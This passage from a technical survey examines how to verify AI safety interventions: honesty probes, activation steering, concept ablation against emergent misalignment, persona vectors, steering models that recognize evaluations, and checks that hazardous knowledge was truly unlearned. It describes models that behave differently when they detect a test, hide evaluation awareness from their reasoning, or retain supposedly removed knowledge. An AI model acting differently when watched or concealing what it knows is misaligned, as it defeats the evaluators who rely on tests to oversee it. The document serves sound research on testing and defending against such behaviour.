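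**Prompts.** The team can label each question by whether the unedited model lied in response, then train the probe on the edited model's activations just before it answers, which is closer to the moment of decision. But if the probe succeeds, that shows only that the activations still differ between questions that used to lead to lies and questions that didn't, and the two sets may differ in topic or tone.

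The team can tell the edited model to lie, for example as a character in a story, and record its activations as it writes. The model produces these lies itself, but a probe trained on them may miss other kinds, as the results on MASK showed. The edited model may also refuse the instruction, which would leave the team with lies only from the cases where the edit worked least well.

**Related behavior.** *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* trains models on an artificial language, then trains them further with some of its rules dropped. The researchers fitted probes on sequences that followed the remaining rules, and used them to test whether the same symbols were still readable where a deleted rule applied. The honesty team could fit a probe on a kind of falsehood that the edit didn't target, such as bluffing in a game, and apply it to questions about company faults.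 A high score would suggest that the model still represents falsehoods about company faults in the same way. A low score would be hard to interpret, because the two kinds of falsehood may never have shared a representation. The team would have to check on the unedited model that a probe fitted to one works on the other.

Whichever source it uses, the team should have someone else, or a judge that played no part in the edit, assign the labels. It should also label both models' examples by the same method. If it labels the unedited model's examples by actual lies and the edited model's by prompts, the score may drop because the labeling method changed.

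## Checking steering and concept removal by what the model does

Suppose the honesty team edits the assistant's activations while it runs instead of changing its weights. As in the toy model, the reading that a developer would normally use as proof then follows arithmetically from the edit, so the evidence has to come from the assistant's answers.

### Building a direction and taking it out

The team gets its direction in the usual way, from the difference between the average activations on prompts that bring out deception and on matched prompts that don't:

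v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the two averages, and dividing by the length of their difference gives v a length of 1. The team can then steer or project:

steering: h′ = h + αv

projection: h′ = h − (v·h)v

If the averages are (4, 3, 1) and (1, −1, 1), they differ by (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). An activation of (2, 1, 3) has a reading v·h of 2. Projection subtracts 2v, which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3), with a reading of 0. Steering with α = −2 has the same effect on this activation, but it would change a reading of 5 to 3 and a reading of 0.5 to −1.5.

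Because v·v = 1, the reading along v is always v·h + α after steering and always zero after projection. A new linear probe may not help either. Projecting out the difference between two averages makes the averages equal, and by the theorem behind LEACE, no linear probe can then do better than a constant guess on the prompts that produced v.

The concept can survive in a direction that those prompts didn't reveal. Let s be 1 for a lie and −1 for a true answer. Suppose that lies told on instruction change only the first entry of a two-entry activation, so the team finds v = (1, 0). Suppose also that lies about company faults appear in both entries, as (s, s). Projecting out v leaves (0, s). Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream. If the next layer adds the second entry to the first, the activation becomes (s, s) again, and the reading along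 v, which was zero right after the projection, returns to full strength.

### What changes in the answers

Zou and colleagues popularized this approach in 2023 as representation engineering, which assumes that concepts correspond to directions that simple operations can strengthen or weaken. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested a truth direction during unlearning. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, to shift its activations on the text to be forgotten, then measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Adding the direction raised accuracy from 39.0% to 44.9%, and projecting it out lowered accuracy to 26.1%. Random directions changed it by less than one point. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that tests general knowledge, fell from 58.4% to 54.9% when the direction was added and to 52.0%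 when it was projected out. Since the truth direction also came from TruthfulQA questions, the effect may not extend to other kinds of falsehood.

A model can keep most of its original behavior even when the reading is zero, as Nadaf (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf built a small set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training. Nadaf gave the model identical text under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, so the difference in activations came from the description.

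Nadaf projected these directions out of an already misaligned model as it ran, which removed 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% interval of 17% to 52%. Projecting out random directions removed none. Readings along the removed directions were zero wherever Nadaf applied the projection, but about two-thirds of the misaligned behavior remained.

Projecting throughout fine-tuning worked much better. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting random directions left them at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Nadaf cautions that a general improvement in the judge's alignment scores would produce the same drop, because both measures use those scores.

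Nadaf also tried to make the removal permanent by projecting the directions out of the weights that write to the residual stream. When Nadaf rebuilt the directions from the edited model, about 97% of the result lay inside the space the edit should have cleared. Adding the directions back brought out misalignment at the same strength as in the unedited model. A trait may remain even if a team can't rebuild its direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports a direction that the standard procedure couldn't extract but that researchers recovered by transferring one from a related model.

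Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed projecting during training in 2025, under the name concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). The model has to learn its task without the unwanted directions. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, compare CAFT's results with those of their own method, GRASP, on a coding model with 32 billion weights. The task was to write insecure code, so a high figure in the last column means that the model kept what it learned:

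| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, directions of greatest variation | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Judge-labeled direction, one pass through the data | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Judge-labeled direction, two passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The last three rows project the weight updates rather than the activations. With the judge-labeled direction, most of the misalignment returned on the second pass. The researchers attribute this to the model learning new directions for it. With GRASP, which takes its directions from the weight changes of a first, unprotected fine-tune, misalignment didn't return. But the 0.0% is based on only eight questions, each asked 100 times, so it covers few situations.

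The percentages in the table exclude incoherent answers. Including them raises the rate for ordinary fine-tuning from 4.0% to 59.1%. Refusals can make an edit look better than it is. On a smaller model trained to give bad medical advice, run-time projection cut misalignment from 2.7% to 0.3%, but the model engaged with only 33% of medical questions.

### Persona vectors and their side effects

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Their procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the vector as a difference in means that suppresses the trait when the steering coefficient α is negative.

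They also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less to produce it. Steering in the other direction can backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to training compensating after subtraction pushed the reading below zero. They ran each condition only once.

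In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested run-time and preventative steering on three open models. Run-time steering reduced sycophancy and hallucination to below 6%, and answers stayed coherent except when steering against hallucination on Llama-3.1-8B, where coherence fell to 40%. But the models showed these traits in only 4% to 34% of cases before steering, so this is weak evidence that run-time steering can remove a strong habit. For preventative steering, the researchers used training data that raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. The strongest setting they tried left sycophancy at 28% to 76% and hallucination at 70% to 95%.

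MMLU accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points as they varied the strength of preventative steering, which might suggest that it had no side effects. Yet the hallucination vector had a large effect on refusals. The success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench, a set of attacks, changed as follows:

| Model | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
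| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Most of this change occurred while the hallucination score was still above 96%, so the vector affected refusals more than the trait it is named after. These side effects were mostly welcome, but with the sycophancy vector, the largest model's compliance with unsafe requests on another benchmark rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run. Neither the trait score nor MMLU would have revealed the changes.

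Tang and colleagues took both the vectors and the trait scores from Chen and colleagues' pipeline. If that pipeline's definition of sycophancy leaves something out, both the edit and the score may miss it. The refusal tests used other judges, so those tests are better evidence about unexpected changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) keeps 20 prompts out of the extraction and scores the answers with GPT-4.1-mini, but new prompts can't correct a judge's mistakes.

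### When a judge picks the features and scores the result

The overlap between building an edit and scoring it is easiest to trace in *BLOCK-EM* (2026), by Ustaomeroglu and Qu. They used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to look for features that caused emergent misalignment. For each candidate, they tested whether adding it made the original model misaligned and whether subtracting it repaired a misaligned one. One judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, determined which features passed. They then added a penalty to fine-tuning that applied whenever any of the 20 chosen features was further in the harmful direction than in a frozen copy of the original model.

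Across six kinds of bad advice and insecure code, misalignment fell by 93%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 points and performance on the narrow task fell by 4%. The final scores averaged Qwen's verdicts with a second judge's, on prompts not used to choose the features. With the strongest penalty on financial advice, the average misalignment rate fell from 40% to 2.8%. Even if Qwen had flagged no misaligned answers, the second judge's rate would have been at most 5.6%. The overlap therefore can't account for the result, though reporting the second judge's results separately would have been better.

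When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment returned. It returned even when they froze every layer after the 20th, so it didn't depend on those layers adapting. The misalignment disappeared when they replaced the layer-20 activations with the original model's during answer generation. A new search at the same layer then found other features that could control the behavior, and penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower. A developer who watched only the original 20 features would have missed the ones that replaced them. The judge-labeled direction in Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' comparison failed in a similar way, but there the return was visible in the judges' final scores.

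### Changing the answer through an unused path

A direction can change the output even if the model normally keeps the concept somewhere else. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They studied activation patching, which runs the model on input B but replaces its reading along v with the reading from input A:

h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

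Their toy network takes a number x and computes the activation (x, 0, x). It then multiplies the three entries by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so the output is x. Only the third entry carries x to the output. The first entry varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0), so the activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The third entry is still 1. The patch changed the output by using the difference in x from the first entry, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is normally dormant. This makes v look as if it stores x.

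The same direction can also make a concept look removed when it is still there. Projecting v out of (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x). The output is then 0 for every input, because the third entry still contributes x but the second now contributes −x. If a later update set the second entry's weight to zero, the output would be x again. A team that tested only the outputs before that update would have concluded that the concept was gone.

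Makelov and colleagues report this effect in language models on two tasks, recalling facts and working out which of two people receives something. They expect it to be common inside layers between two parts of a model that exchange a concept, and less common in the residual stream. They also describe a successful case, where they supported the patching result with other evidence about how the model did the task.

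Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that real activations usually vary partly in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues had tested a direction by keeping only the part that later weights use. In the toy network, even the obviously correct direction (0, 0, 1) fails this test, because patching along it gives 5 but patching along that part alone gives only 1.8. However, the 1.8 comes from a vector shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives 5, so the example is weaker than it looks.

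Wu and colleagues' objection to the evidence is harder to dismiss. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the answers right in the task about two people, but the disputed patches switched its answer to the predicted one in at most 4.2% of cases. They see this as a failure to find the concept at all, since successful patches in their own work reach about 85%. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how far the patch shifted the model's preference between the two names.

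In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) take a position between the two sides, arguing that whether an unnatural activation is harmful depends on the claim it is meant to support. In a small network, they show that adding a difference of means flips the decision by switching on a unit that is silent on every natural input. The decision no longer flips when they move the edited activation back into the natural range. They also show that an edit can be harmless in one context and change the answer in another. They recommend reporting how far edited activations lie outside the natural range and testing the edit in different contexts. For the honesty team, an edit that works through an unusual path is acceptable if the assistant stays honest across many kinds of question, but it wouldn't support a claim that the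 edit had deleted the concept.

### Steering a model that can recognize a test

Behavioral tests rely on a model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Some models can tell when they are being tested, so evaluators have tried to steer them toward behaving as they would in ordinary use. The steering itself lowers the reading on the "this is a test" direction, so a low reading is not independent evidence that the model has stopped recognizing the test.

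The model's written reasoning isn't conclusive either. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

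Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a model to behave visibly differently in tests and in deployment. As Donnelly and colleagues describe it, the model added type hints, optional labels in Python code, during tests but not in deployment. It also treated any contact with a certain fictional evaluation company as a test. Steering toward deployment reduced the type hints, which anyone could confirm by reading the code, without a probe.

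The result shows that steering can change behavior that depends on recognizing a test. The model may still have recognized tests, since steering could have weakened the link between recognition and type hints instead. The company's name was also an unusually clear cue that the model had learned in training.

Hua and colleagues' direction comes from 16 pairs of prompts that differ in whether the model is talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used the same pairs on six open models. At the best layer, the direction separated benchmark questions from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But it barely predicted which answers would mention a test. Its correlation with a judge's scores was always below 0.19, and a random direction did better in four models.

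Steering toward "evaluation" made three of the four steered models mention tests more often. Steering toward "deployment" had no consistent effect, because at least 93.9% of answers already showed no sign of awareness of being tested. With so little awareness to begin with, this test can hardly show that steering removed any. Strong steering also made one model return empty answers.

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model whose visible signal isn't limited to code. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most mentions of testing from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. They then steered the model with Hua and colleagues' direction. The table gives the share of answers containing the symbol:

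| Test material | No steering | Steered toward "evaluation" | Steered toward "deployment" | Told it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 99.9% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9% | 100.0% | 79.1% | 0.5% |
| HarmBench | 5.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary conversations | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Steering toward deployment almost eliminated the symbol on HarmBench, but with the same steering the model still added it to nine in ten MMLU answers. An evaluator who relied on the lowered reading would have missed this. Telling the model that it wasn't in an evaluation nearly eliminated the symbol, so it wasn't just a habit triggered by exam questions.

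The same direction was close to useless as a probe. Just before the model began to reason, the direction predicted the symbol with a median AUROC of 0.485 across four sets of prompts. It scored 0.931 on one set, but there the first word of the prompt was almost enough to identify the symbol. The best alternative, which translates activations into likely words, reached a median of 0.717. A direction can therefore change how a model responds to tests without showing whether the model has recognized one.

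The symbol is also an imperfect guide. It tracks cues that make a question look like an exam, but not suspicions about why someone is asking. In tasks where the model used tools, the symbol rarely appeared even when the researchers told the model it was being evaluated. Its absence in such a task is therefore no evidence that the model thinks it is in ordinary use.

If evaluators steer a model only during tests, detecting the steering could give the model another way to tell tests from ordinary use. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), researchers trained models to report when someone had steered their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of cases involving concepts absent from that training, with no false alarms on unsteered runs. These models were trained specifically for the task, though, and detecting steering didn't help them resist it.

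## Checking that knowledge has been unlearned

Whether a model's weights still contain knowledge of nerve agents is harder to test than how the model answers questions. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the removal of a fact with a simple question: did the World Health Organization begin in 1948 or 1949? The answer is 1948. If it had been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights afterwards no longer depend on which year was correct. In symbols,

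I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute directly whether a large model has unlearned something, so developers rely on indirect checks. From weakest to strongest, these are multiple-choice questions, repeated free-form answers, linear probes, decoders that write out answers from the activations, brief retraining, and comparison with a retain-only model, which never saw the material to be forgotten.

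### Multiple-choice questions and free answers

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard test and a widely used unlearning method, RMU. The test uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%.

A score near 25% doesn't show why a model fails. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RMU left the model with 27% accuracy on WMDP. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model to give the forget text a lower probability than the original model did, left it with 28%. But when the models had to write their own answers, the correct content appeared in 16% of answers after RMU and 2% after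 NPO, compared with 70% for the original model.

NPO's 2% score for free answers partly reflects damage to the model's ability to write anything useful. On one question about virus research, both unlearned models chose the same wrong option. When they had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model wrote an incoherent sentence. The NPO model also scored 46% on the general knowledge test MMLU, compared with 60% for the RMU model.

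Testing one answer per question can also miss knowledge that a model shows only occasionally. A model that answers correctly in 2% of its attempts has a 73% chance of giving at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors whose details researchers first teach to a model by fine-tuning. Before any unlearning, the model scored 26.7% on the standard test, but leakage over 64 samples was 84.3%.

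Repeated sampling can count lucky guesses as leakage. A model that guesses at random among 30 possible years has an 89% chance of guessing the right one within 64 attempts. Guessing may explain an odd result in the same experiments, where leakage rose from 84.3% to 96.7% after RMU. RMU doesn't teach a model the answers, so the increase probably comes from more varied guesses or from mistakes by the model that graded them. Running the same test on a retain-only model would show how much of the leakage is guesswork.

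### RMU and the linear probe

RMU stands for representation misdirection for unlearning, and it acts on the activations at a chosen layer. Before training, the developer picks a random vector u of length 1 and a scaling factor c. According to *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), training then combines two aims, which we can write as minimizing

E_forget ‖h_new(x) − c·u‖² + α E_retain ‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖²

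The first term pushes the activation of every token in the forget text toward the same point, c·u. The second protects the retain text, and α balances them. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) also describes a variant that scales the target's length with the size of the original activations.

Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target is (6, 8). Two passages of forget text have activations (4, 1) and (0, 3), at squared distances of 53 and 61 from the target. After training, their activations are (5.9, 8.1) and (6.1, 7.9), each at a squared distance of 0.02. The distance between the two activations has shrunk from about 4.5 to 0.3, and a small amount of noise can now hide the remaining difference.

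A linear probe needs differences between a model's activations to tell one answer from another. Li and colleagues fitted linear probes to the unlearned model's activations and found that the probes could not recover the answers to the WMDP questions. This check is partly independent of the edit, because the probes were new and the test questions differed from the text used for unlearning. But the unlearning method, RMU, had trained the activations to lose the variation that a probe reads, so a probe's failure near the trained layer mostly confirms that RMU met its training objective. Probing later layers adds little independence, since those layers compute their activations from the ones that RMU changed.

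The knowledge may still be in the model, hidden by noise. *Unlearning via RMU Is Mostly Shallow* reports that RMU works mainly by flooding the activations with "junk" when the topic is hazardous, which makes the output incoherent. Removing the junk restored most of the model's coherence and a significant part of its hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger also note that probes on RMU models have low accuracy even though some prompts can still elicit the knowledge.

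RMU again scored well on linear probes in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026). They trained one probe on the original model and one on the unlearned model to predict whether a text belonged to the forget set, and required the two probes to agree. They define residual knowledge as the information that both probes could use. On Llama with TOFU, it was 0.08 bits after RMU, 0.26 after NPO and 0.41 after gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget text badly. A retain-only model had 0.002 bits.

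The near-zero baseline is a strength of this design, and residual knowledge also correlated with how easily fine-tuning undid the unlearning (0.60 to 0.71, depending on the model family). But the individual estimates are imprecise. By Goel and colleagues' definitions, the information removed and the information remaining should add up to what the original model had, whichever unlearning method is used, but on Llama the sums range from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU. This spread is larger than the gap between any two neighboring methods in their ranking. Recognizing that a text was in the forget set is also different from knowing what it says.

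### Decoders that write answers from hidden states

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a more demanding probe, a decoder that writes out an answer word by word from the activations at one layer. They first proved a theorem about why a model's activations can still contain knowledge that is missing from its output.

A language model computes a score for each possible token, WR + b, from its final hidden state R, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Suppose a model can output only "yes" or "no", and R has two entries, x and s. The score for "yes" is x + s/2 and the score for "no" is −x + s/2. The difference is 2x, so s never affects the probabilities, although anyone who can see R can read s directly.

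The theorem generalizes this example. Let v be a direction such that one step along it changes every token's score by the same amount, give or take ε. Let S be the sensitive fact, μ_S the average reading along v for a given S, and τ² the variance of the noise around that average. Then

information about S in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

information about S in the output, given the prompt ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

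N is the entropy power, which equals the variance for a Gaussian signal. With a signal variance of 15, a noise variance of 1 and ε = 0, the hidden state holds at least 2 bits of information about the fact and the output reveals none. The first bound depends on the layers that compute R and the second depends on the final step, so training can stop the output from revealing the fact without removing the information from the hidden state.

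The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that unlearning methods cause it. It also counts information that doesn't come from memory, because its first bound, unlike its second, doesn't take the prompt as given. If each question has one correct answer, anyone with an answer key can get the answer from activations that merely identify the question, even if the model never learned it. A test of memory therefore has to use a decoder that doesn't have the key.

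Reisizadeh and colleagues addressed this by training each decoder on 80% of the forget questions and testing it on the other 20%. Besides TOFU and WMDP, they used MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles. One question concerns an article in which Elton John recalls the year of a stag party. The correct answer is 2005, and the three unlearned models below share the same original model:

| Unlearning method | Model's own answer | Decoder's answer at layer 28 |
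|---|---|---|
| NPO | 2004 | 2005 |
| SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO | 2000 | 2005 |
| SAM, a variant of NPO built to resist relearning | 2001 | 2005 |

The example is not ideal, because a model could infer the year from John and David Furnish's civil partnership in December 2005, a well-known fact that the unlearning did not target. The broader results are more convincing. On MUSE-News, decoders recovered a significant amount of the articles' wording from the hidden states of several models that reproduced almost none of it in their output. On WMDP, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy at 31.2%, against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, but the decoders extracted more from the RMU model. The linear probes had made RMU look good on the same benchmark.

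The results tables for these experiments have no row for a retain-only model. A decoder trained on hundreds of answers learns what typical answers look like, much as Hewitt and Liang's larger probes learned random tags. TOFU's forget questions cover only 20 authors, with 20 questions each. If the training and test sets had different questions about the same authors, a decoder could learn about an author from the training questions and use this on the test questions. Some of the recovered content may therefore come from the decoder's training.

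### Training against the decoders

Reisizadeh and colleagues then put the decoders into the training objective. Their method, probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS), minimizes

L_forget + α L_retain − β L_decoder

where L_decoder is the average error of decoders at several layers after each has learned to recover the forget text as well as it can. The minus sign means that training favors weights that make even these decoders fail. This is adversarial training of the kind that Elazar and Goldberg tested, so a decoder's failure on a PARS model is no longer independent evidence. The other measures give a fairer picture:

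| Measure, in percent (lower is better) | Before unlearning | Comparison method | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, leakage over 64 samples | 84.3 | 75.9 (NPO) | 73.7 |
| TOFU, correct answers after relearning | – | 20.4 (NPO) | 20.4 |
| MUSE-News, leakage over 64 samples | 96.4 | 83.3 (SAM) | 80.6 |
| MUSE-News, verbatim recall after relearning | – | 41.3 (SAM) | 26.8 |
| MUSE-News, factual recall after relearning | – | 50.1 (SAM) | 45.3 |

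On TOFU, PARS barely reduced leakage, and after relearning it did no better than NPO. Its clearest gain was on MUSE-News, where verbatim recall was about a third lower than with SAM. Even there, a short relearning phase raised the PARS model's recall from 0.9 to 26.8, so PARS seems to make some of the text harder to recover without coming close to erasing it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* reports much larger improvements in its introduction, including perfect forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7% reduction in leakage, but its results tables don't support those figures.

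### Relearning from other facts

Relearning tests work on the weights instead of the activations. The tester trains the unlearned model briefly and measures how much of the supposedly removed knowledge returns. If a little training brings back a lot, the knowledge was probably still there. But Deeb and Roger point out that it is unclear how much training counts as a little. A model might recover after 50 steps because it had kept the knowledge, or because 50 steps are enough to learn it from scratch.

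On MUSE-News, the model unlearned with SimNPO reached 78.9% verbatim recall after relearning. The original model had scored only 56.3% before unlearning, so relearning evidently taught the unlearned model some of the text.

Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by retraining the model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on others. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then split the facts into five groups, retrain the model on four (628 facts) and test it on the fifth (157 facts). The four groups don't help the model guess the fifth, so if its answers on the fifth improve, it must have kept those facts, and the retraining must have undone whatever was hiding them.

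They express the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

with both accuracies measured on the fifth group. In 2024, they tried three kinds of unlearning on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain text, and training on wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material.

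The rate looks somewhat higher than it should, because guessing also earns points. If the original model gets 60% right, a model with no knowledge still gets 25%, which is a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% then means an accuracy of 52.8%, or about 79% of the way from guessing to the original score. Even so, most of the knowledge was still there. Making RMU stronger didn't help much. On the historical dates, accuracy after retraining stayed high even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain questions to 25%.

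Two controls support the method. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented names and birthdays that a model had never seen, then retrained it on some of them. Its accuracy on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, the best result over several learning rates and stopping points. Picking the best result can raise a guessing score by a few points, so the retraining seems to have taught the model almost nothing about the held-out birthdays. In the second, they built a model they knew contained hidden knowledge. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained it to unlearn them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

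The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, recovering some facts might not uncover the rest. The test also can't check whether a model has lost a skill, such as programming, because skills don't divide into independent facts. Knowledge of nerve agents includes both facts and skills, so a developer could use this test to check only part of a claim that a model has unlearned it.

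### When the test supplies the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many tests give the model the information they are supposed to detect. If so, unlearning may work better than these tests suggest. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on up to 500 of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on the remaining questions improved significantly, although it could not have known anything about those authors beforehand. The questions evidently contain patterns that help a model guess. Someone running a relearning test on TOFU could mistake this improvement for the return of forgotten facts.

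The same problem can affect tests that leave the weights alone. In an earlier experiment, researchers searched for a string of 100 tokens that would make an unlearned model answer WMDP biology questions correctly when placed before each question. Accuracy reached nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues compared the information needed for the answers with the information that the string could carry:

answers: 1,300 questions × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

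string: 100 tokens × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

In principle, the string could contain all the correct answers. The first figure is too high, since a model can get a quarter of the questions right by guessing alone. By the standard formula for compressing data with errors, 55% accuracy on 1,300 four-option questions requires only about 380 bits.

But the string may not contain the answers, even though it has room for them. The search used fewer than ten example questions, whose answers total less than 20 bits. More information could have come from the original model, because the search also favored strings that brought the unlearned model's activations close to the original's. The bit count is therefore a reason to doubt the result, but it doesn't show that the string taught the model anything.

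To test this possibility, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorized them, then used seven questions to find a string that worked well on this copy. Adding the string before the questions raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. This would be expected if the string carried answers from the copy to the ordinary model. But the string might also have made the ordinary model better at multiple-choice questions in general, since small models often choose the wrong letter even when they have learned the relevant fact. Repeating the search on a copy that had memorized wrong answers would help to separate these explanations.

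The objection is weaker when the model could learn little from the test itself. Feng and colleagues themselves cite a case in which an RMU model answered 29.9% of the WMDP biology questions. After fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set, it answered 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples of other material can't supply the answers to about 400 more questions, so the model must have kept most of them. Deeb and Roger's held-out facts offer similar protection, at least when the facts are independent.

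A developer can also disturb the weights without using any text related to the forgotten content. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics, and some of the forgotten knowledge returned, though less than after training on the forget text. They also tried quantization, which rounds the weights without using training data and so could not have taught the models the forgotten content. On a benchmark of Harry Potter material, a model unlearned with NPO scored 2.1% on the forgotten content at full precision and 30.3% after compression to 4 bits. On WMDP, the same method's score didn't change, so a model that passes this test may still contain knowledge that rounding doesn't expose.

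Relearning tests can also make unlearning look more successful than it was. Feng and colleagues found that knowledge tends to return after fewer examples when the retraining and unlearning materials share a format, such as multiple-choice questions. A tester who retrains in a different format may see little recovery and wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

### Comparison with a model that never learned

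A test that involves further training can itself teach a model the knowledge being tested. The best way to account for this is to give the same training to a model that was trained only on the retained data. If neither model has the knowledge at the start, they should learn it at about the same speed. If the unlearned model learns it much faster, it probably still had some of that knowledge.

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, made this comparison with small image generators. They unlearned the digit 1 in a model of handwritten digits and male faces in a model of celebrity portraits. Each unlearned model and its retain-only counterpart then received 50 training steps on 20 examples of the forgotten kind. The table divides the increase in forgotten images for each unlearned model by the increase for the retain-only model:

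| Unlearning method | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| UNO-S, a faster variant | 0.29 | 1.53 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | – |

On faces, every method left the model with a head start over the retain-only model. The published ratios correspond to increases of 93 to 107 images out of 128 for the unlearned models, including one not shown here, and 70 for the retain-only model. Even the smallest gap, 23 images, is about three standard errors, so chance in generating the images is unlikely to explain it. Differences between training runs could still matter, because each figure comes from a single run. To account for such differences, Yong and colleagues trained ten retain-only models for each comparison.

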